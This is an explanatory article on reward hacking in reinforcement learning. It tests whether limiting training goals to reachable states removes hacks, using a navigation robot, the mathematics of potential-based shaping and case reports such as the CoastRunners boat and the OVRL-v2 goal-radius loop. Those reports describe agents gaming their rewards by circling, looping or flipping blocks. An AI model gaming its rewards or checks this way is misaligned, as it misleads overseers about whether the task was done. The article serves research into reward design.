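# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning and the restriction of goals to reachable states

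## What reward hacking is and what makes a goal reachable

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever behaviour brings more reward. Reward hacking is a failure of this method in which the agent collects a high reward without doing what its designer intended. The obvious remedy is to rewrite the reward. Another proposed remedy keeps the reward and changes the goals on which the agent practises, so that training never includes a goal the agent could not achieve no matter what it did. This proposal is easily confused with the more modest claim that agents learn faster when their goals are reachable.

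### A robot that drives to a point

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a wheeled robot to drive to a point in an office building without hitting anything. The state is everything that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position, the direction it faces and the location of the walls. The robot observes only part of this, through a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby surfaces and a positioning system that gives the distance and direction to the target. An action is a forward speed and a turning speed. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, which training adjusts. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position until the robot reaches a final state or runs out of time.

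The designer expresses the task through the reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives two possible rewards for a maze. The agent could lose 1 point at each time step, so that shorter paths score higher, or it could earn 100 points for finding the exit and lose 10 for hitting an obstacle. The agent maximizes a sum of rewards over the whole episode, which *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) writes as the expected value of γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 100 that lies fifty steps ahead is worth about 60 now at γ = 0.99, but only about half a point at γ = 0.9.

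A robot that can drive to only one point is of little use, so designers train a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an extra input. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, write it as π(a|s,g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. Their reward is 0 when the agent is within a small tolerance of the goal and −1 otherwise. Training also needs a rule for picking goals, called the goal distribution. For the office robot, Chiang and colleagues wanted targets that were out of sight, such as around a corner, but close enough that the robot wouldn't need a plan of the building.

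A sparse reward is one that arrives only on success. A robot trained with a sparse reward starts by moving at random and may never come near its target. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* explains that the robot then gets −1 at every step of every attempt, so it can't learn from the reward which actions were better. Designers therefore add auxiliary rewards for things that tend to go along with success.

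Chiang and colleagues kept the reward separate from the task. The task is to come within a set distance of the target, and the robot either succeeds or fails. The reward is a weighted sum of six terms, which cover time, distance to the target, collisions, turning, clearance from the nearest obstacle, and arrival. The researchers trained policies under many different sets of weights and kept the set whose policy was best at reaching targets, regardless of how much reward it earned. They needed to search because poorly chosen weights can reward a robot for something other than reaching the target. The clearance term grows with the distance to the nearest obstacle, so giving it too much weight might produce a robot that stays in the middle of the largest room. A reward for speed would encourage a robot to drive in circles, since it would collect that reward at every step.

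### What counts as reward hacking

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, defines reward hacking as an agent's discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Other researchers call it specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and stacking it is hard, and the agent instead flipped it over, which also raises the bottom face.

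Reward hacking requires the reward that the designer wrote down to be high while the intended task goes undone. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) turns this into a formal condition on pairs of reward functions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds the restriction that the reward must correlate with the designer's aim under some ordinary base policy. The robot's speed fits this restriction, because among robots that are sensibly driving towards a target, the faster ones arrive sooner. The correlation fails only when training optimizes hard for speed itself.

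Dharna and colleagues distinguish hacks that exploit a flawed reward from hacks that exploit an environment with too few constraints. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because reward and environment define the task together. In the game CoastRunners, for instance, a boat circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing its race, and they doubt it would have done so on a track without the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues likewise count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. The goal distribution is also part of that specification, so changing it could in principle remove a hack, even when the fault seems to lie in the reward.

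Several other failures look like reward hacking if judged by behavior alone. The simplest is failure to learn. A robot that turns aimlessly on the spot may be hacking its reward, or it may have learned nothing yet. A video won't show which, but the reward record will, because reward is high for a robot that is hacking and low for one that is untrained. The two are easy to confuse in work on unreachable goals, because such goals can produce robots that have learned nothing.

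A software fault leads to reward hacking only when a policy earns reward by exploiting it. Suppose that the robot's arrival sensor fires whenever the robot bumps a certain doorframe. This is only a bug until some policy earns reward by bumping the doorframe. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that, to an agent that finds such a bug, the bug is just how the environment works, and using it is as valid a strategy as any other. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, in which case the poorer one ends up closer to what the designer wanted. If an experiment finds no hacking, the task may therefore be sound, or the learner may just be too weak to find a hack.

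Goal misgeneralization is the failure hardest to tell apart from reward hacking. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no other reward. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned to move right, and nothing in its training distinguished that from getting the coin. Likewise, the office robot could learn to head for doorways if all its training targets happened to be in them.

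Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it still followed and received repeated penalties. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. The reward record also helps distinguish misgeneralization from reward hacking, because a misgeneralizing agent scores badly in the new situation under a correct reward, whereas a hacking agent scores well under a faulty one.

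The difference between reward hacking and goal misgeneralization matters for any test of the goal restriction, because changing the training tasks is a known way to reduce misgeneralization. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that in some levels the best way to pursue the wrong goal is also a best way to pursue the right one, so training on those levels never discourages the wrong goal. If an agent behaves better after its goals are changed, one therefore has to check that it had been reward hacking. It may also have been doing both, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows for.

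### Three senses of "feasible"

A goal is reachable if some policy can achieve it from the start state within the episode. It is within current ability if the agent's current policy achieves it in some attempts but not all. Current ability changes during training, while the set of reachable goals stays the same as long as the environment and the time limit do. Researchers use "feasible" in different senses. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, call a reachable goal "valid" and require only that some policy have a non-zero chance of achieving it. They use "feasible" for the probability that the agent's current policy achieves the goal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in a chapter on generating molecules with chosen properties, uses "feasible" for what Racanière and colleagues call valid.

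An agent can properly achieve a goal and still earn no reward, because the reward depends on a check that can miss the success. In language model training, the check is done by a grader, which is a program or another model that accepts or rejects an answer. For the robot, it is done with a position sensor and a distance calculation. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot in the real world perceives its surroundings imperfectly, so designers often end up rewarding a partial measure of the task.

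A robot can never reach a point inside a wall, however long the episode lasts, but a point far down a corridor may be unreachable only because the episode is too short. In the simulated navigation task of *DD-PPO* (2019), one forward action moves the agent 0.25 metres, so an episode of 200 actions would cover at most 50 metres, and no policy could reach a target 60 metres away. With 300 actions, the agent could reach the same target if the route were fairly direct.

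| Target | Can some policy reach it in time? | Does the present policy sometimes reach it? | Does a proper arrival earn the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, 3 metres ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inside a wall | No | No | No arrival is possible |
| 60 metres away, 200 actions allowed | No | No | No arrival is possible in time |
| Round a corner, early in training | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| A spot where the sensor fails | Yes | Yes | No |

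In the reward record, every row except the open floor looks the same because the success reward never comes. A designer who deletes every goal that has never produced a reward will delete the wall goal, but also the corner goal, which the robot would have learned to reach a little later. The deletion will also hide the broken sensor, which failed to register that the robot was driving to the right spot.

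Sensors and distance checks can also be too lenient. Chiang and colleagues define arrival by distance from the target, without mentioning obstacles in between. If the target lay just behind a partition thinner than the permitted distance, a robot on the wrong side would count as having arrived, so it could reach the formal goal without completing the intended task. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports that agents with a success zone of 0.36 metres around the target did tend to stop along its edge, and so failed whenever their estimate of their own position was slightly off. The error was in the agents' tracking, not in the distance check. The researchers then added a reward for stopping nearer the centre.

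### The claim under test

The claim is that if every training goal is reachable, the intended behaviour pays best and the hack disappears.

There is a sensible argument for restricting goals to reachable states. Suppose a robot gets an auxiliary reward for speed and its target is inside a wall. No policy can earn the success reward, so most of the remaining reward comes from speed, and driving in fast circles may well be the best policy available. It is hard to call this a hack, because the intended task is impossible. But a single network serves all targets, so a habit of circling learned on impossible targets could carry over to possible ones. Removing the impossible targets keeps the robot from practicing circling on them.

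The argument depends on there being an auxiliary reward. In the molecule-generating setting of *Effective Reward Specification*, an infeasible goal gives zero reward whatever the model does, so the harm is mild. The useless samples are "not harmful in themselves", are easy to filter out, and mainly waste effort. The argument also doesn't fully establish the claim. If a target is reachable, the robot can get the success reward, but that reward may not exceed what it would collect by circling for the same episode. The robot may also not find the target. If the target is around a corner, an untrained robot may collect speed reward from its first attempt but take a very long time to reach the target even once.

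Direct evidence on the claim comes from the mathematics of auxiliary rewards, case reports of agents that went in circles, and experiments that give language models impossible tasks and count the hacks. Most experiments with simulated agents and walking robots instead measure whether choosing better goals speeds up learning, which it could do even if a hack still yielded as much reward as before.

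## Theory: when circling pays more than arriving

Suppose the office robot earns 1 point for every step it drives at full speed, in any direction. An episode lasts 100 steps and the target is 20 steps away. Reaching the target earns a bonus, B, and ends the episode. A robot that circles for the whole episode earns 100 points. One that drives straight to the target earns 20 points for speed plus B, so it earns more than the circling robot only if B is greater than 80.

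The 80 points are the speed reward that the robot gives up by arriving, since the episode ends with 80 steps unused. Discounting shrinks this loss because the robot would have earned those points later. At γ = 0.99 they are worth γ + γ² + … + γ⁸⁰ at the moment of arrival, which is about 55, so a bonus of 60 would be enough. At γ = 0.9 they are worth only about 9.

Without discounting, arriving at a target d steps away in an episode of H steps earns more than circling only if the bonus exceeds H − d. Nearby targets therefore need the largest bonus. In a 100-step episode, it must exceed 97 for a target 3 steps away, but only 10 for one 90 steps away. Longer episodes also raise the threshold, so a designer who gives the robot more time to reach distant goals may make circling the better option for nearby ones. If the bonus is 100 and the designer doubles the episode to 200 steps, the robot can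 reach targets twice as far away. But for a target 20 steps away, arriving still earns 120, while circling now earns 200 instead of 100. Discounting limits the effect. At γ = 0.99, the speed reward the robot gives up by arriving is never worth more than 99, however long the episode.

The robot could also circle for 80 steps and then drive to the target, arriving on the last step. Without discounting, this earns 100 + B, which beats both of the other policies whatever the bonus. A winding route of 100 steps earns the same, so the robot can do this without tracking time. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay gains about a point of speed reward and reduces the bonus by 1%, so driving straight to the target is best only if B is more than 99. Whether this delay counts as reward hacking depends on whether the designer wanted the robot to arrive promptly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that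 a bonus given at every step can favour longer routes or a delayed ending. A bonus given only once can't accumulate this way, although it can still change which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Adding targets that no policy can reach

This case ignores loitering and assumes that a share u of the targets lie behind a wall with no way round. The robot earns 20 points by driving 20 steps towards such a target, then hits the wall and earns nothing more. If its policy treats all targets alike, driving towards them earns 20 + (1 − u)B on average, while circling still earns 100.

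| Bonus B | Share of targets behind the wall | Driving to the target earns | Circling earns | Which pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 100 | Driving to the target |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 100 | 0.3 | 90 | 100 | Circling |
| 50 | 0 | 70 | 100 | Circling |
| 50 | 0.3 | 55 | 100 | Circling |

With a bonus of 100, circling scores higher than arriving once over a fifth of the targets are behind the wall. The proposed repair, removing those targets, makes arriving the better policy again. With a bonus of 50 the repair fails, because circling scores 30 points more even when the robot can reach every target. Discounting at 0.99 leaves this pattern in place. It raises the threshold for a bonus of 100 to about 45% of targets, and with a bonus of 50 arriving still never scores higher.

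These results assume that the robot gets stuck at the wall. Let c be the number of points by which a blocked attempt falls short of circling, which is 80 in the example. Driving to the target then pays more than circling when

(1 − u)(B − 80) > u × c.

The left side is the robot's average gain from the targets it can reach, and the right side is its average loss on the others. Removing the unreachable targets makes the right side zero, but it can't make B − 80 positive. If the robot turns away from the wall and circles for the remaining 80 steps, it loses nothing on a blocked attempt, so c is zero. Any bonus above 80 is then enough without the repair, even if most targets are unreachable. The repair changes which policy is better only when the bonus exceeds 80 and the losses from failed attempts outweigh the gains.

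### Targets that the robot can reach but usually misses

An untrained robot may fail nearly every time to reach a target round a corner, even though the target is reachable. If its current policy reaches the target with probability p and otherwise gets stuck, driving towards it earns 20 + pB on average, the same formula as before with p in place of 1 − u. At B = 100, the robot must succeed more than 80% of the time for heading to the target to earn more than circling. A robot that succeeds once in ten attempts earns 30 on average, the same as if nine in ten targets were inside walls. It would need a bonus above 800 to earn more by heading for the target.

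The difference is that p can rise with practice, provided the robot keeps trying. But reinforcement learning shifts a policy towards whatever currently yields more reward, so a robot that starts to favour circling tries for the target less often and has fewer chances to improve. This is an argument for training on goals within the robot's current ability, which is a tighter restriction than reachability. Even this restriction may not prevent circling here, because easy targets tend to be close, and arriving at a close target forfeits more speed reward. At B = 100, the robot must reach a target 3 steps away more than 97% of the time for the attempt to yield more reward than circling.

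In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) describe a version of this problem in which a robot can do better by giving up. Their simulated robot could end an episode at any time. It lost 0.01 points per step and gained 2.5 if it stopped within 0.2 metres of the target. With only those rewards, they reason, a robot that seldom reaches its target would learn to end the episode at once. Ignoring discounting, a 100-step attempt loses 1 point, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 40%. The robot had 500 steps to reach its target, but travelling to one 300 steps away would lose more points than it gained, even if success were certain.

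Yokoyama and colleagues supplemented those rewards with one for shortening the remaining route, which they faded out over the first 80 million of 150 million training steps. They did not test whether a robot would quit if trained without this extra reward. By the time that reward was gone, the robot had a better chance of reaching its goals than at the start of training. It had learned that carrying on could lead to the large reward, and it kept going. One of their robots, which could turn while moving, succeeded in 98.8% of test episodes when the extra reward was faded out and 93.2% when it stayed throughout, with the same goals in both cases.

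### If the robot can tell which targets are blocked

A goal-conditioned policy receives the goal as an input, so it can treat targets differently. If the robot could recognize blocked targets from the start, then with a bonus above 80 the best policy would circle when the target was blocked and drive to it otherwise. The average return is the sum of each target's return, weighted by how often that target comes up. If the policy can choose its behaviour for each target separately, the best behaviour for one target doesn't depend on how often the others come up. Deleting the blocked targets therefore wouldn't change the robot's best behaviour on the remaining ones.

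Unreachable goals therefore do harm only if something ties the robot's behaviour on one target to its behaviour on another. Limited information can do this. The office robot is given the distance and direction to its target but senses only nearby surfaces, so a target inside a wall and a target round a corner may look the same from where it starts. In the formula, u is then the share of blocked targets among those that look alike, which may be much higher or lower than the share in the whole training set. The robot gets more information when it reaches the wall, however, and a policy that tracks how long the robot has been stuck can give up and start circling, which brings c back towards zero.

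The shared neural network also ties targets together, because it may carry a habit from one to another even when the robot could in principle tell them apart. Calculations based on the best policies can't measure this effect, because they assume that training has already found those policies. Measuring it requires training the same network with and without the unreachable goals.

### A reward that gives circling no advantage

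The other way to deal with the circling robot is to replace the speed reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known faults in auxiliary rewards to a missing mathematical property and gave methods for building rewards that have it. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

The method begins by giving every state s a score Φ(s), its potential. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives

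F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the original reward. Without discounting, this is just the change in potential. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the auxiliary rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. On a closed loop the last state is the same as the first, and the sum is zero.

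Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate this with a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal, beyond the right-hand end, earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. Moving right and then left now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this for ever. If the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move right still earns an extra 3 points, but a move left loses an extra 3. The pair of moves then loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added any reward.

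With discounting, a loop of T steps that starts and ends at s₀ earns (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is generally not zero. If the potential is −20 at the start and 0 at the target, and γ = 0.99, a ten-step loop earns about 1.9 points of auxiliary reward. But it also delays all later reward, so the 20 points of auxiliary reward for going straight to the target are worth only 18.1 after the loop. The total is 20 either way, and no policy can raise its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common statement that a loop earns nothing.

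The same holds for the choice of action in every state. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best Q available in the next state. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of that equation, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) on the right. The result is the corresponding equation for the problem with the auxiliary reward, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, the best action stays the same.

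#### The circling robot with a potential

Suppose the robot gets no speed reward, and the potential is minus its straight-line distance to the target in steps. Without discounting, the robot earns a point for each step towards the target and loses one for each step away. A full circle therefore nets zero, while driving straight to the target earns 20 + B.

The comparison also depends on where the episode ends, because the auxiliary rewards along any path sum to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). To keep the end state from influencing the choice of policy, the potential must be zero in every state where an episode can end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this includes the state in which a fixed time limit cuts the episode off. The circling robot's last step therefore raises its potential from −20 to 0 and earns it 20 points. Circling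 earns 20 points in total, while driving to the target earns 20 + B.

A robot stuck at the wall also ends up with 20. If a share u of the targets is unreachable, driving towards the target earns 20 + (1 − u)B on average, which is more than circling earns as long as the bonus B is positive and the robot can reach some of the targets. Unreachable targets therefore can't make circling the better policy under this reward, so they don't need to be removed to prevent it. The robot also gains nothing by loitering, because with discounting a detour only delays the bonus.

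#### Conditions and limits of the theorem

If γ is less than 1 and episodes never end, the potential must be bounded. Otherwise, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) may not shrink to zero, and the auxiliary reward can change which policy is best. If γ equals 1, the proof that Klassen presents requires every policy to eventually reach a final state, after which there is no more reward. The office robot's time limit meets this requirement. Because the robot's target changes between episodes, the potential must also depend on the goal. *Magnetic Field-Based Reward Shaping for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a version of the theorem for this case.

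Designers sometimes deliberately drop the condition on final states. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the potential of final states as it is, which may change the best policy but has a stronger effect on learning speed. The office robot would then earn points for finishing near the target, and if it got stuck against the near side of the wall, it would keep every point it had earned on the way there.

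*Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem's converse: if an auxiliary reward can't be written in terms of a potential, then there is some environment and some original reward for which adding it makes every optimal policy wrong. Such a reward can still be harmless in many environments. Bahrpeyma likewise reads the converse as meaning that no auxiliary reward without a potential is safe in every environment. Speed reward, for example, has no potential, because a circling robot keeps earning it, but with a bonus of 120 and γ = 0.99 the robot's best policy is still to drive straight to the target. A designer who uses speed reward therefore has to check the sizes of the rewards, which isn't necessary with a potential.

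Potential-based shaping also preserves faults in the original reward. It subtracts the same amount, Φ(s₀), from the return of every policy that starts in s₀, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same. If the arrival sensor accepts robots on the wrong side of a partition, they will still earn the bonus, and if quitting was a weak robot's best option, it still will be. Yokoyama and colleagues added a reward based on the change in distance, but didn't correct for where the episode ended. A robot that moved closer therefore kept what it had earned, while one that quit at the start got none of the extra reward. This departure from the theorem gave their untrained robot a reason to keep going.

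The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a robot will learn faster, or that it will learn the best policy at all. In theory, adding a constant to every potential doesn't change the ranking of policies, but Bahrpeyma reports that when Müller and Kudenko did this with neural networks, it measurably changed how well the shaping worked.

### When two rewards can disagree

The circling example compares two policies, but a learning robot passes through a great many on its way to the one it ends up with. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues ask when a designer can be sure that no improvement in the specified reward, at any point, makes the robot worse at what the designer wants. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the specified reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The two rewards are hackable,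 relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

That is, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but is really a loss.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates hackability with a cleaning robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The owner values each room at 1 point. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, its reward and the owner's are unhackable, because a worse result for the owner never earns the robot more points. If the robot gets a point for the attic alone, they are hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

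This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. The main theorem concerns much larger sets. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are equivalent. Roughly, a set is open if slightly changing the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any way, gives another policy in the set. One example is the set of all policies that choose actions at random and give each action some chance of being chosen.

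The proof works because returns are linear in discounted visit counts, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. A policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Each policy is then a point in space, with its visit counts as coordinates, and each reward is an arrow that shows the direction in which returns rise. If two arrows point in different directions, some small move goes up along one and down along the other, and an open set has room for that move. The move is impossible only if the arrows point the same way, which means the rewards are equivalent, or if one arrow has no length, which means its reward is trivial.

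The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come within some fixed distance of the best return under the specified reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

Finite sets of policies are different, because a small move away from one policy may not land on another. Skalse and colleagues show that for a finite set there is a reward that is unhackable with respect to the true reward, yet neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They find it by gradually rotating the true reward's vector until two policies are tied, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result, requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If the set has only two policies, for example, a reward that ties them is trivial.

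The exception guarantees only that some safe reward exists for a finite set of policies, and the designer's reward may not be one. With a bonus of 50, the office robot's speed reward ranks circling above arriving, and those two policies are enough to make it hackable, even if the set contains no others.

Potential-based shaping fits the theorem without needing the exception. It subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the shaped reward ranks policies exactly as the original does. The two rewards are therefore equivalent, so the pair is unhackable even on the set of all policies. If the original reward ranks policies as the true reward does, the shaped reward does too.

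### Whether fewer goals mean fewer policies

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking either by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling how hard training optimizes. Removing goals can act like a limit on policies when the set is very small. Suppose the true reward is the share of episodes in which the robot arrives, the bonus is 100, and the only two policies are driving straight and circling. If 30% of the targets are behind the wall, driving straight earns 90 points and arrives 70% of the time. Circling earns 100 and never arrives, so the two rewards are hackable. If the designer removes the blocked targets, driving straight scores higher on both rewards, and they become unhackable.

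Adding a clumsy robot that reaches its target half the time and gets stuck otherwise makes the rewards hackable again. With every target reachable, the clumsy robot earns 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70 points, while a robot that circles still earns 100 without ever arriving. Untrained robots are clumsy, so any realistic set of policies will include some like this. A guarantee that covers only two well-chosen policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the specified reward. But such a guarantee doesn't cover the intermediate policies produced during training.

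In the framework of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the goal is most naturally part of the state, together with the robot's position. The goal distribution then determines which states an episode can start in. Removing the blocked goals removes every state that contains one, including those starting states. In the remaining states, the robot can still do everything it could before. It can drive to the target, circle, or mix the two in any proportion. The set of all policies on the smaller problem still contains an open set, so the impossibility theorem still applies.

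The theorem assumes that every state is reachable, meaning that some policy can visit it. Under this assumption, a specified reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward is hackable on the set of all policies. Making every goal reachable therefore can't by itself guarantee that reward hacking won't occur.

But the lack of a guarantee is a weak objection to the repair. The definition of hackability counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, even if training would never reach either one. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is arguably too strict, and stress that rewards can be hackable without any hacking occurring. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise points out that hackability doesn't show whether the trained policy does well or badly. With a bonus of 100, for example, the office robot's rewards are hackable whether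 or not a third of its targets are behind a wall, yet removing those targets changes which of its two main options yields more reward.

Limiting the policies requires a different kind of constraint, such as one that keeps a policy close to states whose rewards people have checked. Such a constraint can rule out circling even when the robot would get more reward by circling. No choice of targets can do this when the bonus is 50.

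## Case reports: agents that spun, circled or retraced their steps

Several research groups have trained agents that moved in loops instead of finishing their task. In most cases each lap earned reward, as it does for the office robot with a speed reward. One agent spun on the spot, which earned nothing but avoided penalties. Only the loops that earn reward fit the definition of reward hacking. The choice of goals probably matters more for the spinning agent than for the others.

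### Loops that pay on every lap

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. Later writers usually cite the experiment for a bicycle that rode in circles. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the agent in such a system got a positive reward whenever it made progress towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so circling brought more reward than reaching the goal.

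Suppose the reward was 1 point for each metre of progress toward the goal, with no penalty for moving away. A bicycle riding in a small circle of radius R approaches a distant goal for half of each lap, so it earns 2R points for every 2πR metres travelled, or about a third of a point per metre. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 point per metre but stops at 1,000 points. Circling overtakes that total after about 3,140 metres, if we ignore discounting and any reward for arriving.

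Discounting can reverse the comparison, because riding straight earns its points sooner. At γ = 0.99 per metre, riding straight is worth about 99 points and circling forever is worth about 32. Circling is the better policy only if γ is above roughly 0.9996. The missing penalty therefore explains why circling earned reward, but may not explain why the agent preferred it to riding straight.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) give another reason why a bicycle might circle. The designer adds a reward for balancing, which can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may do best to keep circling. The slides suggest adjusting the sizes of the two rewards, but say this is tricky in practice. Neither account explains how Randløv and Alstrøm fixed the problem. If the fault was the missing penalty, potential-based shaping would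 remove it. Randløv and Alstrøm report that they solved the task, so the bicycle could reach its goal, and removing unreachable goals would not have helped.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is a first-hand account of the CoastRunners boat. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Its agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

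OpenAI proposed three remedies. Designers could train the agent to imitate people, who would nearly all try to finish the race. They could also have people rate its attempts, or train it on many similar games so that it could infer their usual goal. OpenAI didn't test any of these on the boat, and warned that the last could carry over a wrong assumption from one game to another. Restricting the agent to reachable goals would have changed nothing, since the finish was already reachable. Removing the lagoon from the track might have worked, as Dharna and colleagues suppose, but that changes the environment, not the goal.

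Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, built a small environment, LapGridWorld, specifically to produce this kind of hack, so it isn't evidence of how often designers run into one by accident. The agent moves on a rectangular track and gets 3 points each time it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers want it to go round clockwise, but an agent trained on the reward alone steps back and forth on a single dollar tile and earns more than an expert that goes round the track.

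Anwar and colleagues repaired the agent's behaviour in LapGridWorld without changing the reward or the goal. Their program learned from examples of the expert's laps which actions the expert avoids in which states. They then trained the agent to maximize the original reward while almost never taking those actions. Over five training runs, the agent came to perform as well as the expert. A variant of an existing imitation method did equally well, but a simple classifier that separated expert behaviour from ordinary behaviour did much worse. Both successful methods limit which policies the agent may use.

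### Crossing the edge of the goal area

A more complicated loop appeared in a simulated robot that navigates indoors. Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, gave the agent a photograph taken somewhere in an unfamiliar building and trained it to go there and stop within 1 metre of the spot. They first used a reward that Al-Halah and colleagues had proposed, which has five parts:

- 5 points for stopping within 1 metre of the goal
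- 5 more for facing within 25 degrees of it when stopping
- the reduction in walking distance to the goal at each step, in metres
- the reduction in the angle to the goal at each step, in radians, but only inside the 1-metre radius
- a loss of 0.01 points per step

The turning reward was meant to make the agent finish with the goal in view, but it applied only inside the radius around the goal. The agent learned to enter this area, turn towards the goal, leave, turn away where this carried no penalty, and enter again, without ever ending the episode.

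Suppose each visit gains a quarter-turn, worth about 1.57 points, and a lap takes 20 steps, for a penalty of 0.2. The distance rewards cancel over the lap, so the agent nets about 1.37 points. Over a 1,000-step episode, it can complete 50 laps and earn about 68 points, compared with 10 for stopping correctly. With discounting at γ = 0.99, however, the loop is worth more than stopping only if each lap gains more than about a third of a full turn.

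Yadav and colleagues repaired the reward by defining the angle as π (180 degrees) everywhere outside the radius. The agent now gains points when it enters, gains more by turning to face the goal, and loses all of them if it leaves. They chose this definition because it makes the turning reward the change in a potential. Their formula leaves out the discount factor that the theorem requires. If training discounts later rewards, a lap can still yield a small gain, because the agent gains the points before it loses them. They still saw no hacking with the corrected reward.

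With the old reward, after about 300 million of 500 million training steps, reward rose sharply while the success rate in unfamiliar buildings dropped. With the corrected reward, performance improved steadily. The success rate was 76.5% with the old reward and 82.0% with the corrected one. A measure that also accounts for how direct the route is rose from 44.1% to 58.7%. Yadav and colleagues took each figure from the point in training with the highest success rate. With the old reward, that point likely came before the drop, so the comparison probably understates the harm.

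Changing the reward had a smaller effect on an agent with a smaller visual network. Its success rate barely moved, from 60.6% to 59.9%, but its route measure rose from 27.9% to 33.5%. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the hack because it becomes apparent only in large enough experiments. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' point that a weak learner may fail to find a hack that a stronger one exploits.

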